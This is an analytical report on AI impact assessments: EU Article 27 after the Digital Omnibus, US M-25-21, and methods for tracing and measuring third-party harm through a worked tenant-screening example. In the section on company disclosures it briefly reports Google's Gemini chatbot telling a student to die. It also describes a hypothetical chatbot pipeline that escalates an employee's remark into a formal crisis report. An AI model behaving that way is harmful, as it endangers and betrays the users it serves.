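Assessments based on human rights tend not to treat one person's gain as cancelling another's harm. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces these assessments to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, a company's support for human rights in one area doesn't offset a failure to respect them in its own operations. For example, a bank that funds a homeless shelter must still deal with a lending system that discriminates.

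Mantelero wrote the note for researchers who apply for EU funding, and it isn't official EU guidance. Under the note's method, assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Each rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people are exposed and how hard the harm would be to remedy. Assessors don't average the ratings, so a low risk to privacy doesn't offset a very high risk to equal treatment.

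Even with separate ratings, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. European human rights law often uses a proportionality test for this decision. A measure that interferes with a right may be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Benefits matter, but the deployer has to explain why a less harmful design wouldn't work nearly as well. A landlord could not defend 1,000 wrongful rejections simply by pointing to £6.0m of savings if a quick, inexpensive human check of each rejection would prevent most of them.

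M-25-21 has no such test. It lets agencies count any positive outcome, including better customer experience, as an expected benefit, but limit the cost analysis to direct costs. The memorandum also sets no level of harm above which the official may not sign.

### EU law after the Digital Omnibus

On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that kept Article 27 but delayed it. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a company sold a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and nobody substantially modified it later, its private customers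 would therefore not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment.

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed how deployers may reuse a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Under the old Article 27, the rights assessment had to "complement" the privacy assessment. A deployer may now refer to relevant sections of the privacy assessment, or include parts of it, where these already meet an Article 27 obligation, but still has to cover whatever the privacy assessment missed.

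Campaigners disagree about how much this matters. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), welcomes the result. Some companies had wanted to abolish the rights assessment, and during negotiations there was a risk that privacy assessments would effectively replace it. ECNL had recommended cross-references. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection.

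The law clearly doesn't allow that shortcut, but EDRi's worry about practice is reasonable. According to Rijo, Mantelero's note finds that privacy assessments cover other rights only to a limited extent, even though they are supposed to consider them. A deployer who begins by copying from one will often be working from a document about data security, which may contain nothing on what happens to a family without a home.

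The EU's AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for the assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* opened it for comment from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which has no heading for benefits, so a completed form will not by itself support a net-benefit claim. An accompanying draft notice explains which deployers need an assessment. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had suggested clarifying this, especially for private companies that provide public services.

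### The tenant-screening system under each framework

The example is set in the UK, where none of the six frameworks binds a private landlord, though data protection law probably does. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), from the board of EU privacy regulators, lists systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as a reason to do a privacy assessment, and UK law has a similar criterion. A system that decides who may rent a home is a strong candidate for such an assessment.

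Suppose instead that the landlords were in an EU country after December 2027 and the system was new. Annex III doesn't mention private tenant screening by name, so whether they would need an impact assessment depends on what the software evaluates. If it judges whether applicants can afford the rent and are likely to pay, it may well count as assessing creditworthiness. The Act's recitals support this reading, because they give access to housing as one reason for treating credit scores as high-risk. Every landlord using the system as a business would then need an assessment. If the software only looked for past noise complaints, a private landlord probably wouldn't need one.

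Landlords might not have to write the assessment themselves, because Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the system's provider. This would save a landlord with three flats a lot of work, but thousands of landlords could then rely on a document written by the company that profits from selling them the system.

The Canadian and US frameworks would apply only if a federal body used the system for its own decisions. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets access to public housing, but the memo doesn't cover private landlords, however large. Anyone could choose to apply the other three frameworks. The table shows which losses each framework would probably reveal if it were applied.

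| Framework | Must private landlords use it? | Wrongly rejected applicants | £5 of each applicant's time | Councils' £0.5m | Staff who did the manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 27 | In the EU, probably if it scores creditworthiness | Yes | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Canada | No | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| US M-25-21 | No | Yes | Perhaps, as customer experience | Unlikely | Unlikely |
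| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| HUDERIA | No | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| Job impact tool | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An assessor can easily miss the councils. Article 27 covers natural persons and groups of them, and a council is neither. The US cost analysis covers the agency's direct costs, which don't include costs that reach a council months later. ISO/IEC 42005 gives the assessor the best reason to look for the councils because it includes indirect effects, but the assessor still needs a method for tracing those effects.

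The job impact tool would miss all the losses in the original example but might identify one it left out. Landlords save money partly because staff no longer check applications by hand, and the example assumed no other effects, including losses to those staff. Suppose 100 of them had earned £30,000 a year each and took six months to find equally good jobs. Together they would lose £1.5m, reducing the net benefit from £2.0m to £0.5m.

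### How organisations carry out assessments

Many people who build or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess its effects on rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Providers generally knew about risks to privacy and equal treatment, but many overlooked other rights. Companies whose software assesses children's reading, for example, often failed to consider the right to education. Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm, although the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes.

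These were interviews, so they can't show how common each failing is, and they took place before Article 27 applied to anyone. A good template could help, but it can prompt a company to consider the right to education without explaining how a wrong reading score might affect a child.

US federal agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to bring their high-impact AI into line with M-25-21 or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review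 was unfinished. The Departments of Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security were among those that hadn't published updates.

Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two office assistants at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since software that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassifying a system removes the duty to assess it, so outsiders need to see the reasons.

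M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). An agency could argue that a manager makes the real decision, but that argument is weak if the manager almost always follows the AI's ranking. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact even with human oversight.

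Waivers could become another way to avoid the requirements. FedScoop found very few waivers in April 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive the Department of Homeland Security issued in October lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even a ban on a particular use.

Canada has published assessments for longer than most governments, but it has published few. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tried. At the time, the government had published fewer than 20 assessments, so the public register has little information about most government AI. This doesn't prove that departments broke the rule, because many tools don't make decisions about people and some predate it.

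New York City's hiring law shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, which compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The audit is narrower than an impact assessment but relies on similar self-reporting. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer can decide that its tool isn't covered without telling anyone.

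In a 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, New York State's comptroller looked at 32 companies the city had already reviewed. The city had found one case of non-compliance, and the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

### The complaint that assessors choose convenient impacts

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a measure institutions create to evaluate a system, not simply a harm that an assessor discovers, and that it may capture the harm badly. They draw examples from several fields, including environmental and privacy assessment. If the people who suffer the harm have no part in choosing the measure, an organisation can do well on its assessment while they are no better off.

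The tenant-screening company could easily do this without lying. It might define the impact as the share of applications on which the software disagrees with experienced staff, and find that it is only 2%. That number doesn't distinguish an applicant who found another flat the next day from one who spent two months in a hostel. It would also hide any unfairness in the staff's own decisions. The company could reduce that share every year without asking rejected applicants what happened to them.

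*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the law professor Andrew Selbst, explains why companies are likely to make such choices. Regulators depend on companies for information and expertise, Selbst argues, so companies inevitably have a lot of discretion. Companies also want to avoid liability and make money. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit will prefer an assessment that finds few problems, and a product manager will prefer one that doesn't delay the launch. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will do much in the short term to make companies consider and reduce harms early.

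Neither critique concludes that governments should give up on assessments. Selbst replies that assessments have a second purpose, creating records from which regulators can learn. These can be useful even if companies comply imperfectly. If 200 landlords all measure accuracy and none measures homelessness, a regulator learns what to require next. But this works only if the regulator receives the assessments and has staff to read them. Article 27 at least meets the first condition, since it requires deployers to send in their results.

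Metcalf and colleagues want affected people and outside experts to help decide what counts as an impact. That would directly address the tenant-screening company's choice of measure, because a rejected applicant would be unlikely to suggest agreement with staff as the main test. Consulting them can be slow and expensive, though, and the people who take part may not represent those who lose most.

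Defenders of rights-based assessment also propose taking the list of possible impacts out of the company's hands. Mantelero's note gives examples of AI affecting rights under 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so an assessor who follows it can't leave out housing or education because they are awkward. This is an improvement, but the company still decides how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. An assessor could call wrongful rejection unlikely because it happens to 1% of applicants, or nearly certain because it will happen to about 1,000 people. FRA says self-assessment works only with oversight from independent bodies that have enough money and expertise. Those bodies should check whether an assessor bases likelihood on the percentage or the number of people.

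### Whether assessments change decisions

Privacy assessments offer the best comparison. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied two US government programmes that used radio chips or biometric data at borders. The Department of Homeland Security and the State Department had the same legal duty to assess privacy. Homeland Security took it fairly seriously in its visitor-tracking programme, while the State Department produced a very thin assessment of its electronic passports. The State Department improved the passports' security after outside experts objected and the public sent in more than 2,000 comments, nearly all hostile.

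Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to privacy expertise within the agency and scrutiny from outside it. Comparing two programmes can't prove this, but it does show that the same legal duty can lead to very different work. An assessor inside a company will probably need a senior colleague who takes the work seriously and an outsider who can see the result.

The withdrawals at US agencies in 2026 show that a deadline can also change decisions. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices, which include an impact assessment. But an agency can meet every practice by documenting a serious harm, having a colleague review it and getting an official to sign. It can then keep using a system that the assessment found to be bad for people.

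Amsterdam went further with Smart Check, a system meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described how the city tested it for bias, consulted a council that represented welfare recipients, and tried to correct the problems it found. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. After the city adjusted it, a live trial showed new bias against Dutch nationals and women, and the system did no better than human caseworkers. The council had objected well before the trial, but the city abandoned the system only in 2023, after its own figures showed no benefit to offset the harm.

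## Tracing harm to people who never use the system

An assessor has five common ways to trace a loss from a landlord's software to a council's housing bill. They can map the people around the system, follow its effects one response at a time, work through a list of known harms, hold a workshop, or ask the people who may lose.

Many teams do none of these. Do and Jiang (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer science researchers, who generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no formal process for it, and academia rewards fast publication, so a thorough method that takes months will probably go unused.

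### Mapping direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design is an approach to building technology around what matters to the people it affects. Practitioners sort those people into direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with either. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes fourteen methods, starting with this way of sorting stakeholders.

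To make a stakeholder map, an assessor first describes the system and the setting in which people will use it. The assessor then lists the direct and indirect stakeholder groups, notes how each might gain or lose, and ranks them by which to study first. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual ranking rule, which is to start with indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and large groups who are moderately affected.

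The direct stakeholders in the tenant-screening system are landlords and the applicants who fill in its forms, though applicants are still third parties to a net-benefit claim. The indirect stakeholders include applicants' children, relatives who take them in, and councils. An assessment under the EU's Article 27 can leave out councils, but a *Glossary* of value sensitive design terms includes organisations and institutions as stakeholders.

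Kegalle and colleagues tried the method on shared e-scooters in Melbourne. They analysed three months of trips and found that most started or ended within ten metres of a footpath, so they gave pedestrians and cyclists priority over shops and public transport operators. They then interviewed 23 people: six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company. They say they would have missed some groups, such as residents near busy parking spots, if they hadn't considered shared space. That is plausible, but no second team mapped the same service in another way, so it is unclear how much the method added. All six pedestrians were under 35, so the interviews included no older pedestrians, for whom a collision can be much more serious.

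Asking only users can give a misleading picture. *The watcher and the watched* (2006) studied a camera that showed a public plaza live on a large screen in an office above it. Researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 120 others, some watching the screen and some being watched. More women than men expressed concerns. Women raised them equally whether they were watching or being watched, while men's answers depended on which group they were in.

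A map can also include people whom designers would rather ignore. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) imagine software that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison earns more if the software overestimates the risk, and so counts as a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value. Ajmani and colleagues think this shows that the definition of a stakeholder is too broad. This is a good objection to letting every stakeholder help design a system, but a weaker objection to using the map to find gains and losses, because an assessor can note that the prison owner profits from mistakes without asking for the owner's advice.

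### Following one response at a time

Losses are hard to estimate from a map that only lists who might lose, so the assessor uses causal tracing to work out how each loss would reach them. The assessor starts with one output of the system, such as a wrongful rejection, and asks who receives it, what they might do next, how many would do each thing, and how much that would harm or benefit other people compared with the baseline. The assessor then repeats these questions for each response. The result is a branching diagram that gives the number of people, the size of the loss or gain, and the source of evidence for every branch.

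Iden, Zwarg and Abdou (2025), in *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies*, suggest using keywords to find less obvious branches. Their list includes energy, transportation, employment and social interaction, and they apply it to every phase of a system's life, from specification to decommissioning. An assessor might think of the staff who used to check applications when considering "employment", and of the relatives who have a family sleeping on their sofa when considering "social interaction".

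Here is the chain for the tenant-screening system. The figures it adds to the original example are also invented.

The software rejects 1,000 applicants whom staff would have accepted, and landlords let the flats to other people instead. Most of the new tenants already had somewhere to live, but suppose 100 of them leave temporary rooms earlier as a result and save £1,000 each. An assessor looking only for losses would miss this gain of £100,000.

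Suppose 500 of the rejected households manage alone, 300 move in with relatives and 200 go to their councils. The relatives' and councils' costs come on top of each household's £3,000. If extra food and heating cost each set of relatives £400, relatives lose £120,000 in total. Some relatives are tenants who aren't allowed long-term guests. If three of the 300 lose their tenancies as a result, at £4,000 each, that adds £12,000.

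Who bears the councils' £0.5m loss, and how large it is, depends on whether the councils can find extra money. If they can, they pay for 200 more rooms and the loss stays with them. If their housing budgets are fixed, they can house these families only by turning away 200 others. Suppose going without a room leaves each of those other families £4,000 worse off, which is more than the room would have cost the council. The total loss is then £0.8m. This replaces the councils' £0.5m, because adding the two would count the same rooms twice.

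| Who gains or loses | Number | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 100,000 applications | +£60 | +£6.0m |
| Applicants wrongly rejected | 1,000 people | −£3,000 | −£3.0m |
| All applicants, in time | 100,000 people | −£5 | −£0.5m |
| New tenants who leave temporary rooms | 100 people | +£1,000 | +£0.1m |
| Relatives who take households in | 300 households | −£400 | −£0.12m |
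| Relatives who lose their own tenancies | 3 households | −£4,000 | −£0.012m |
| Councils, if they find extra money | 200 households | −£2,500 | −£0.5m |
| *or* other families, if budgets are fixed | 200 families | −£4,000 | −£0.8m |
| Everyone together | | | +£1.97m or +£1.67m |

The system still has a net benefit, but with fixed budgets some of the largest losses fall on families who never applied for one of these flats. These families have no reason to connect a council's refusal with a landlord's software.

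### Cascades inside the system

Some chains of harm start before the software gives its answer. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that an AI product usually combines parts controlled by different companies. Evaluators tend to test either the main model alone or the finished product without looking inside it. Neumann and Singh want them to also examine the "cascade", the effects that build up as the parts feed into one another.

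Their example is a mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One part of the system retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis. The employee's passing comment ends up in a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, and none of the makers could see the whole process.

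Something similar could happen in tenant screening. A data company might mark a debt as "possibly this person's", the screening software might treat every such mark as a real debt, and the landlord's website might hide all applicants below a certain score. An applicant could lose a flat because of a stranger's unpaid phone bill. An assessor who tested only the screening software, using accurate records, would miss this error.

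Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often cascades cause harm. Their method deals with the companies and components that make up an AI system, so it wouldn't find the relatives or the council. But it helps with the first part of the chain, where somebody can still fix the problem. An assessor who knows only that 1,000 people were wrongly rejected can't tell whether to call the data company, the software company or the landlord.

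### When to stop tracing

A common objection to tracing indirect harm is that it has no clear stopping point. A crowded flat might affect a child's exam results, which might affect the child's career, and so on. Like the all-affected principle, a stakeholder map could in theory include everyone on Earth. Ajmani and colleagues note that value sensitive design leaves researchers to decide which stakeholders are important. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, agree that listing all indirect stakeholders can seem intractable and say there is no formula for choosing among them. They suggest considering who has little say in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm, and who might benefit unexpectedly.

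Long chains are also speculative. If a chain has five links and each has an independent 50% chance, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance. An assessor who dislikes a system could keep inventing chains of harm until the total turned negative, and one who likes it could do the same with benefits.

An assessor doesn't need to know every effect, though, only enough to make the decision. That gives tracing a stopping point. For each branch not yet followed, the assessor can estimate a ceiling:

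Ceiling = most people it could reach × highest plausible probability × largest plausible loss to each

The assessor adds up the ceilings and stops tracing when their sum is too small to change the decision. In the tenant example, the more cautious total is £1.67m, so the net benefit would be negative only if the untraced losses exceeded that amount. The assessor can ignore untraced gains here because they would only make a positive total larger. If the total were negative, the assessor would need ceilings for the gains instead.

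Suppose two branches remain. In the first, more relatives might lose their tenancies than the three already counted. If another 10% of the 300 did, at up to £10,000 each, they would lose at most £0.3m, which is too little to change the verdict. In the second, rejected applicants might have to move too far away to keep their jobs. The £3,000 covers missed work but not a lost job. If up to 10% of the 1,000 lost up to £20,000 each, the total could reach £2.0m, enough to change the verdict, so the assessor has to investigate. If a survey then found that only 1% had lost a job, the loss would be at most £0.2m. The net benefit would still be at least £1.47m, far more than the £0.3m at stake in the first branch, and the assessor could stop.

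Adding the ceilings together matters because twenty branches of £0.1m each look negligible one at a time but would together wipe out the net benefit.

The decision may be about how to use the system as well as whether to use it. A £0.3m loss can't outweigh a £1.67m benefit, but it could justify spending £0.1m on human checks that would prevent it. An assessor should therefore keep tracing a branch if it might reveal a worthwhile fix. Possible deaths and other extreme losses need their own entries even when they are too unlikely to affect the total.

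This still involves speculation because the ceilings are guesses, but leaving a branch out is also a guess, since it treats the loss as zero. The assessor can limit how far these guesses distort the assessment by marking which links are based on records, research or judgement, and by tracing gains as far as losses. Where nobody can suggest a credible ceiling, the assessor should say so and give the switching value instead.

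### Working from a list of harms

Tracing works only for branches that somebody thinks of. A harm taxonomy, which is an organised list of the ways a technology can hurt people, can prompt an assessor to think of more. Renee Shelby and colleagues published a widely used one for AI in 2023. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, summarise its five main types:

- **Allocative harms**, in which people lose opportunities or resources, such as a flat.
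- **Quality-of-service harms**, in which a system works worse for some groups, for example by misreading foreign documents.
- **Interpersonal harms**, such as loss of privacy, control or wellbeing.
- **Representational harms**, such as stereotyping people who receive benefits as bad tenants.
- **Social system harms**, which are broad effects such as deeper inequality or environmental damage.

The assessor draws a grid with stakeholders down the side and types of harm along the top, then fills in each cell with how that harm might reach that group. The assessor should have a reason for leaving any cell empty.

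ECHO is a more elaborate version that links harms to their technical causes. Tantalaki and colleagues considered five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as unrepresentative training data, in medical diagnosis and hiring. With GPT-4's help, they chose four stakeholders in each field and wrote 40 short scenarios, one for each pairing of bias and stakeholder. They then asked 251 students at two European universities to read two scenarios each and choose up to two harms per scenario from a list based on Shelby's taxonomy. They also had GPT-4 answer the same questions and pooled its answers with the students'.

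The answers varied sensibly with the setting. When a diagnostic model was too simple to capture the differences between patients, 80% of respondents chose worse health as a harm to the patient. When a company had tested its hiring model on unrepresentative data, 72% chose lost opportunities for the applicant. But the statistical evidence that different biases lead to different harms was strong for only one of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder, and four others passed only a lenient test. Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence.

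Tantalaki and colleagues didn't compare ECHO with another method, so their study shows that people can use it but not that it finds more harms. ECHO is also poorly suited to second-order harm. The four stakeholders in hiring were applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company, which leaves out anyone who supports a rejected applicant. The researchers dropped social system harms because such harms are too diffuse to attribute to particular technical decisions. That made sense for a study of technical causes, but an assessor of tenant screening would have to include the councils and relatives.

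### Workshops and stories

*Consequence Scanning*, by the British think tank Doteveryone, describes a workshop that a product team can fit into its normal work. Doteveryone recommends holding one when the team first conceives a product, when it plans future work and when it creates a new feature. The team asks what the intended and unintended consequences are, which positive ones to focus on and which ones to mitigate. It records the answers and makes somebody responsible for acting on them.

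The team behind GOV.UK Forms, which helps British government services make online forms, tried this before opening its product to more users. *Consequence scanning* (2023), a post on a government design blog, describes a one-hour workshop with two facilitators. Participants first wrote down consequences on their own, using prompts such as "Who might not benefit when Forms is open for all?" They then sorted the consequences into those the team could act on, influence or only monitor, and voted on which risks to tackle first. Afterwards the team turned the results into tasks. It found that the method worked best on a narrow, well-defined question and that an hour left too little time for discussion.

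The participants came from different disciplines, but all worked on the product. mySociety's *What is consequence scanning?* says the workshop works best with people from both sides of a service. In the tenant-screening example, that would mean inviting rejected applicants as well as landlords. A council housing officer would be even more useful for finding second-order harm, because rejected families go to the officer.

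Two experiments suggest that stories can help people think of more harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health tool. One group started straight away, another first read short stories about the tool, and a third also discussed the stories with simulated experts. In the first group, 79% of the harms fell into three of 17 types: worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. The researchers also measured how evenly each group's answers were spread across the types, and found a spread equivalent to using about five types equally in the first group, eight in the second and 13 in the third.

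The sample was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately. The study measured how varied the harms were, not how likely they were. Still, the differences were large, and only the discussion group mentioned political and cultural harms.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied practitioners who are harder to interest in responsible AI (RAI). At one technology organisation, data scientists largely ignored the templates for assessing harm, and one team filled them in afterwards just to show clients. The researchers then asked 29 practitioners, most of them not already committed to responsible AI work, to look for harms in their own projects. Each did one task without stories and a second with either plain or vivid stories written by a language model. In one vivid story,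 maintenance software detects that few people use a building's accessible lift and keeps delaying its repairs, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours.

| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

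Because the task without stories always came first, practice or tiredness may explain some of the change within each group, but they don't easily explain the difference between the groups, which did the tasks in the same order. One participant, who builds tools for writing code, thought a vivid story "very implausible" but then realised that his own system might work worse for code written by people who don't use English.

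Nahar and colleagues found, however, that vivid stories were slightly less relevant than plain ones and sometimes too dramatic. A frightening story can make a remote harm feel likely, so a team should use stories to find branches and then apply the ceiling test before adding anything to the total.

### Why complaints miss people

Waiting for complaints, the simplest way to find the people who lose out, misses anyone who doesn't know what caused their loss, which may include the rejected applicants themselves. A relative knows only that the family needs somewhere to stay, and the software's effect on a family whom the council turns away is even more indirect. Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness, because somebody has to recognise an incident before reporting it.

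Even people who know what happened may not act. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups with a shared interest often fail to pursue it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore weighs the time and money helping would take against their own small share of the benefit, and many leave it to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake find it much easier to act together.

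Suppose a £20,000 campaign could persuade the company to drop the extra forms that cost each applicant £5 in time. Applicants would gain £0.5m together, 25 times the cost of the campaign, but no single applicant would pay £20,000 to save £5. Now suppose 50 large landlords handle half of all the applications, and the software saves each of them £60,000. Any one of them could spend £20,000 on a campaign to protect the software and still gain, so a regulator that counted letters would hear mostly from landlords.

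Olson thought that large groups could organise if they offered members something that non-members couldn't get. A tenants' union might attract members with legal advice and then use their fees to campaign for all tenants. People also join campaigns out of anger or principle, and the internet has made it easier to find others with the same problem, but that helps only people who know they have it. The 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants each have a good reason to complain, with £3,000 at stake, but they are scattered across the country and can't easily tell a wrongful rejection from an ordinary one.

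Open consultations have the same problems, since they attract people who already know about the system and have time to respond. An assessor can instead recruit a panel of affected people. Starting with the stakeholder map, the assessor has staff recheck a sample of rejections by hand and randomly invites some of the applicants who were wrongly rejected. The assessor pays them for their time, so they don't have to volunteer for everyone else's benefit. The assessor asks each person what they did after the rejection, who helped and what it cost, then asks the helpers the same questions. This way, the assessor can reach a relative or housing officer who may not know about the software. The panel then checks the causal diagram for missing branches. The process produces a corrected diagram, a record of disagreements and a written reply from the deployer.

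Affected people can notice things that designers miss, as the welfare recipients' council did with Amsterdam's Smart Check. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which involving parents helped designers of child-welfare software better understand how it could fail.

Panels are much better at finding common losses than rare ones. If 20% of wrongly rejected households go to their council, a random panel of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% lose a job, the chance is only about 18%. To find the rarer losses, the assessor would need to run a larger survey or ask people who see many such cases, such as debt advisers and staff at homeless shelters.

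## Measuring losses that records and averages leave out

Once an assessor knows who might lose, they need to find out how many people do lose, and how much. The easiest evidence to get is existing records. For AI, these are mostly companies' own reports and public incident databases, which collect cases, largely from the press, in which AI hurt someone. Both leave out many of the third parties who lose.

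### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about their material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. A company therefore has to disclose a harm to somebody else only if that harm could cost the company money, for example through a fine or a lawsuit.

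In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked how many real harms get through that filter. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. A Claude model then sorted the incidents and the AI risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination, security flaws and false information. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The researchers could then see whether a company had warned investors about a type of risk before an incident of that type, and whether it did so in its next filing.

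In 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the incident. In 950 of these (50.0%), no company involved disclosed that type of risk at either point. A company disclosed it both before and after in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only before in seven.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Two filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, one from before the incident and one from after, both covered that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms that same month cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

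| Incidents | Share whose risk type no company involved disclosed |
|---|---|
| All 1,901 | 50% |
| Harmed individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harmed groups of people | 53% |
| Harmed society | 78% |
| System failures | 33% |
| Social system harms | 98% |

System failures include breakdowns, errors and attacks on the AI. Social system harms here mean damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power, a narrower category than the one of the same name in Shelby's taxonomy. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because somebody can usually make a company pay for a crash, while no particular person can sue over a less well-informed public. The pattern fits that explanation, but the researchers observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't rule out that some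 companies faced a cost without disclosing it.

A company may disclose a risk without mentioning anyone else it could hurt. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, the relevant passages mentioned harm only to the company itself, such as damage to its reputation from errors.

The share of undisclosed cases fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because disclosed cases rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. This overstates the improvement, since the number of undisclosed cases stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. Companies started warning about many kinds of AI risk at once after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They seldom did so in response to their own mistakes, and only 6% of new warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. For social system harms, the undisclosed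 share hardly changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

These figures depend on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share falls to 42% overall and to 58% for social system harms. The researchers preferred the finer categories because, under the broad ones, a warning about chatbot errors would count as a warning about damage to the news media. That choice seems right, but it makes the 98% figure less certain. On the other hand, the matching method favored companies, since a sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosure.

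The study also leaves out private companies, although Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases rely on press coverage, which focuses more on large companies in English-speaking countries. And because filings exist to protect investors, a harm missing from them doesn't show that a company broke the law.

A company can't support a net-benefit claim by listing only the losses that match the risks in its filings, because those filings can leave out whole types of harm. Alphabet, for example, had already disclosed the relevant risk type in 66% of its system failures, but in none of its social system harms. Companies that had only deployed a system somebody else provided had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided one.

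### Who appears in incident databases

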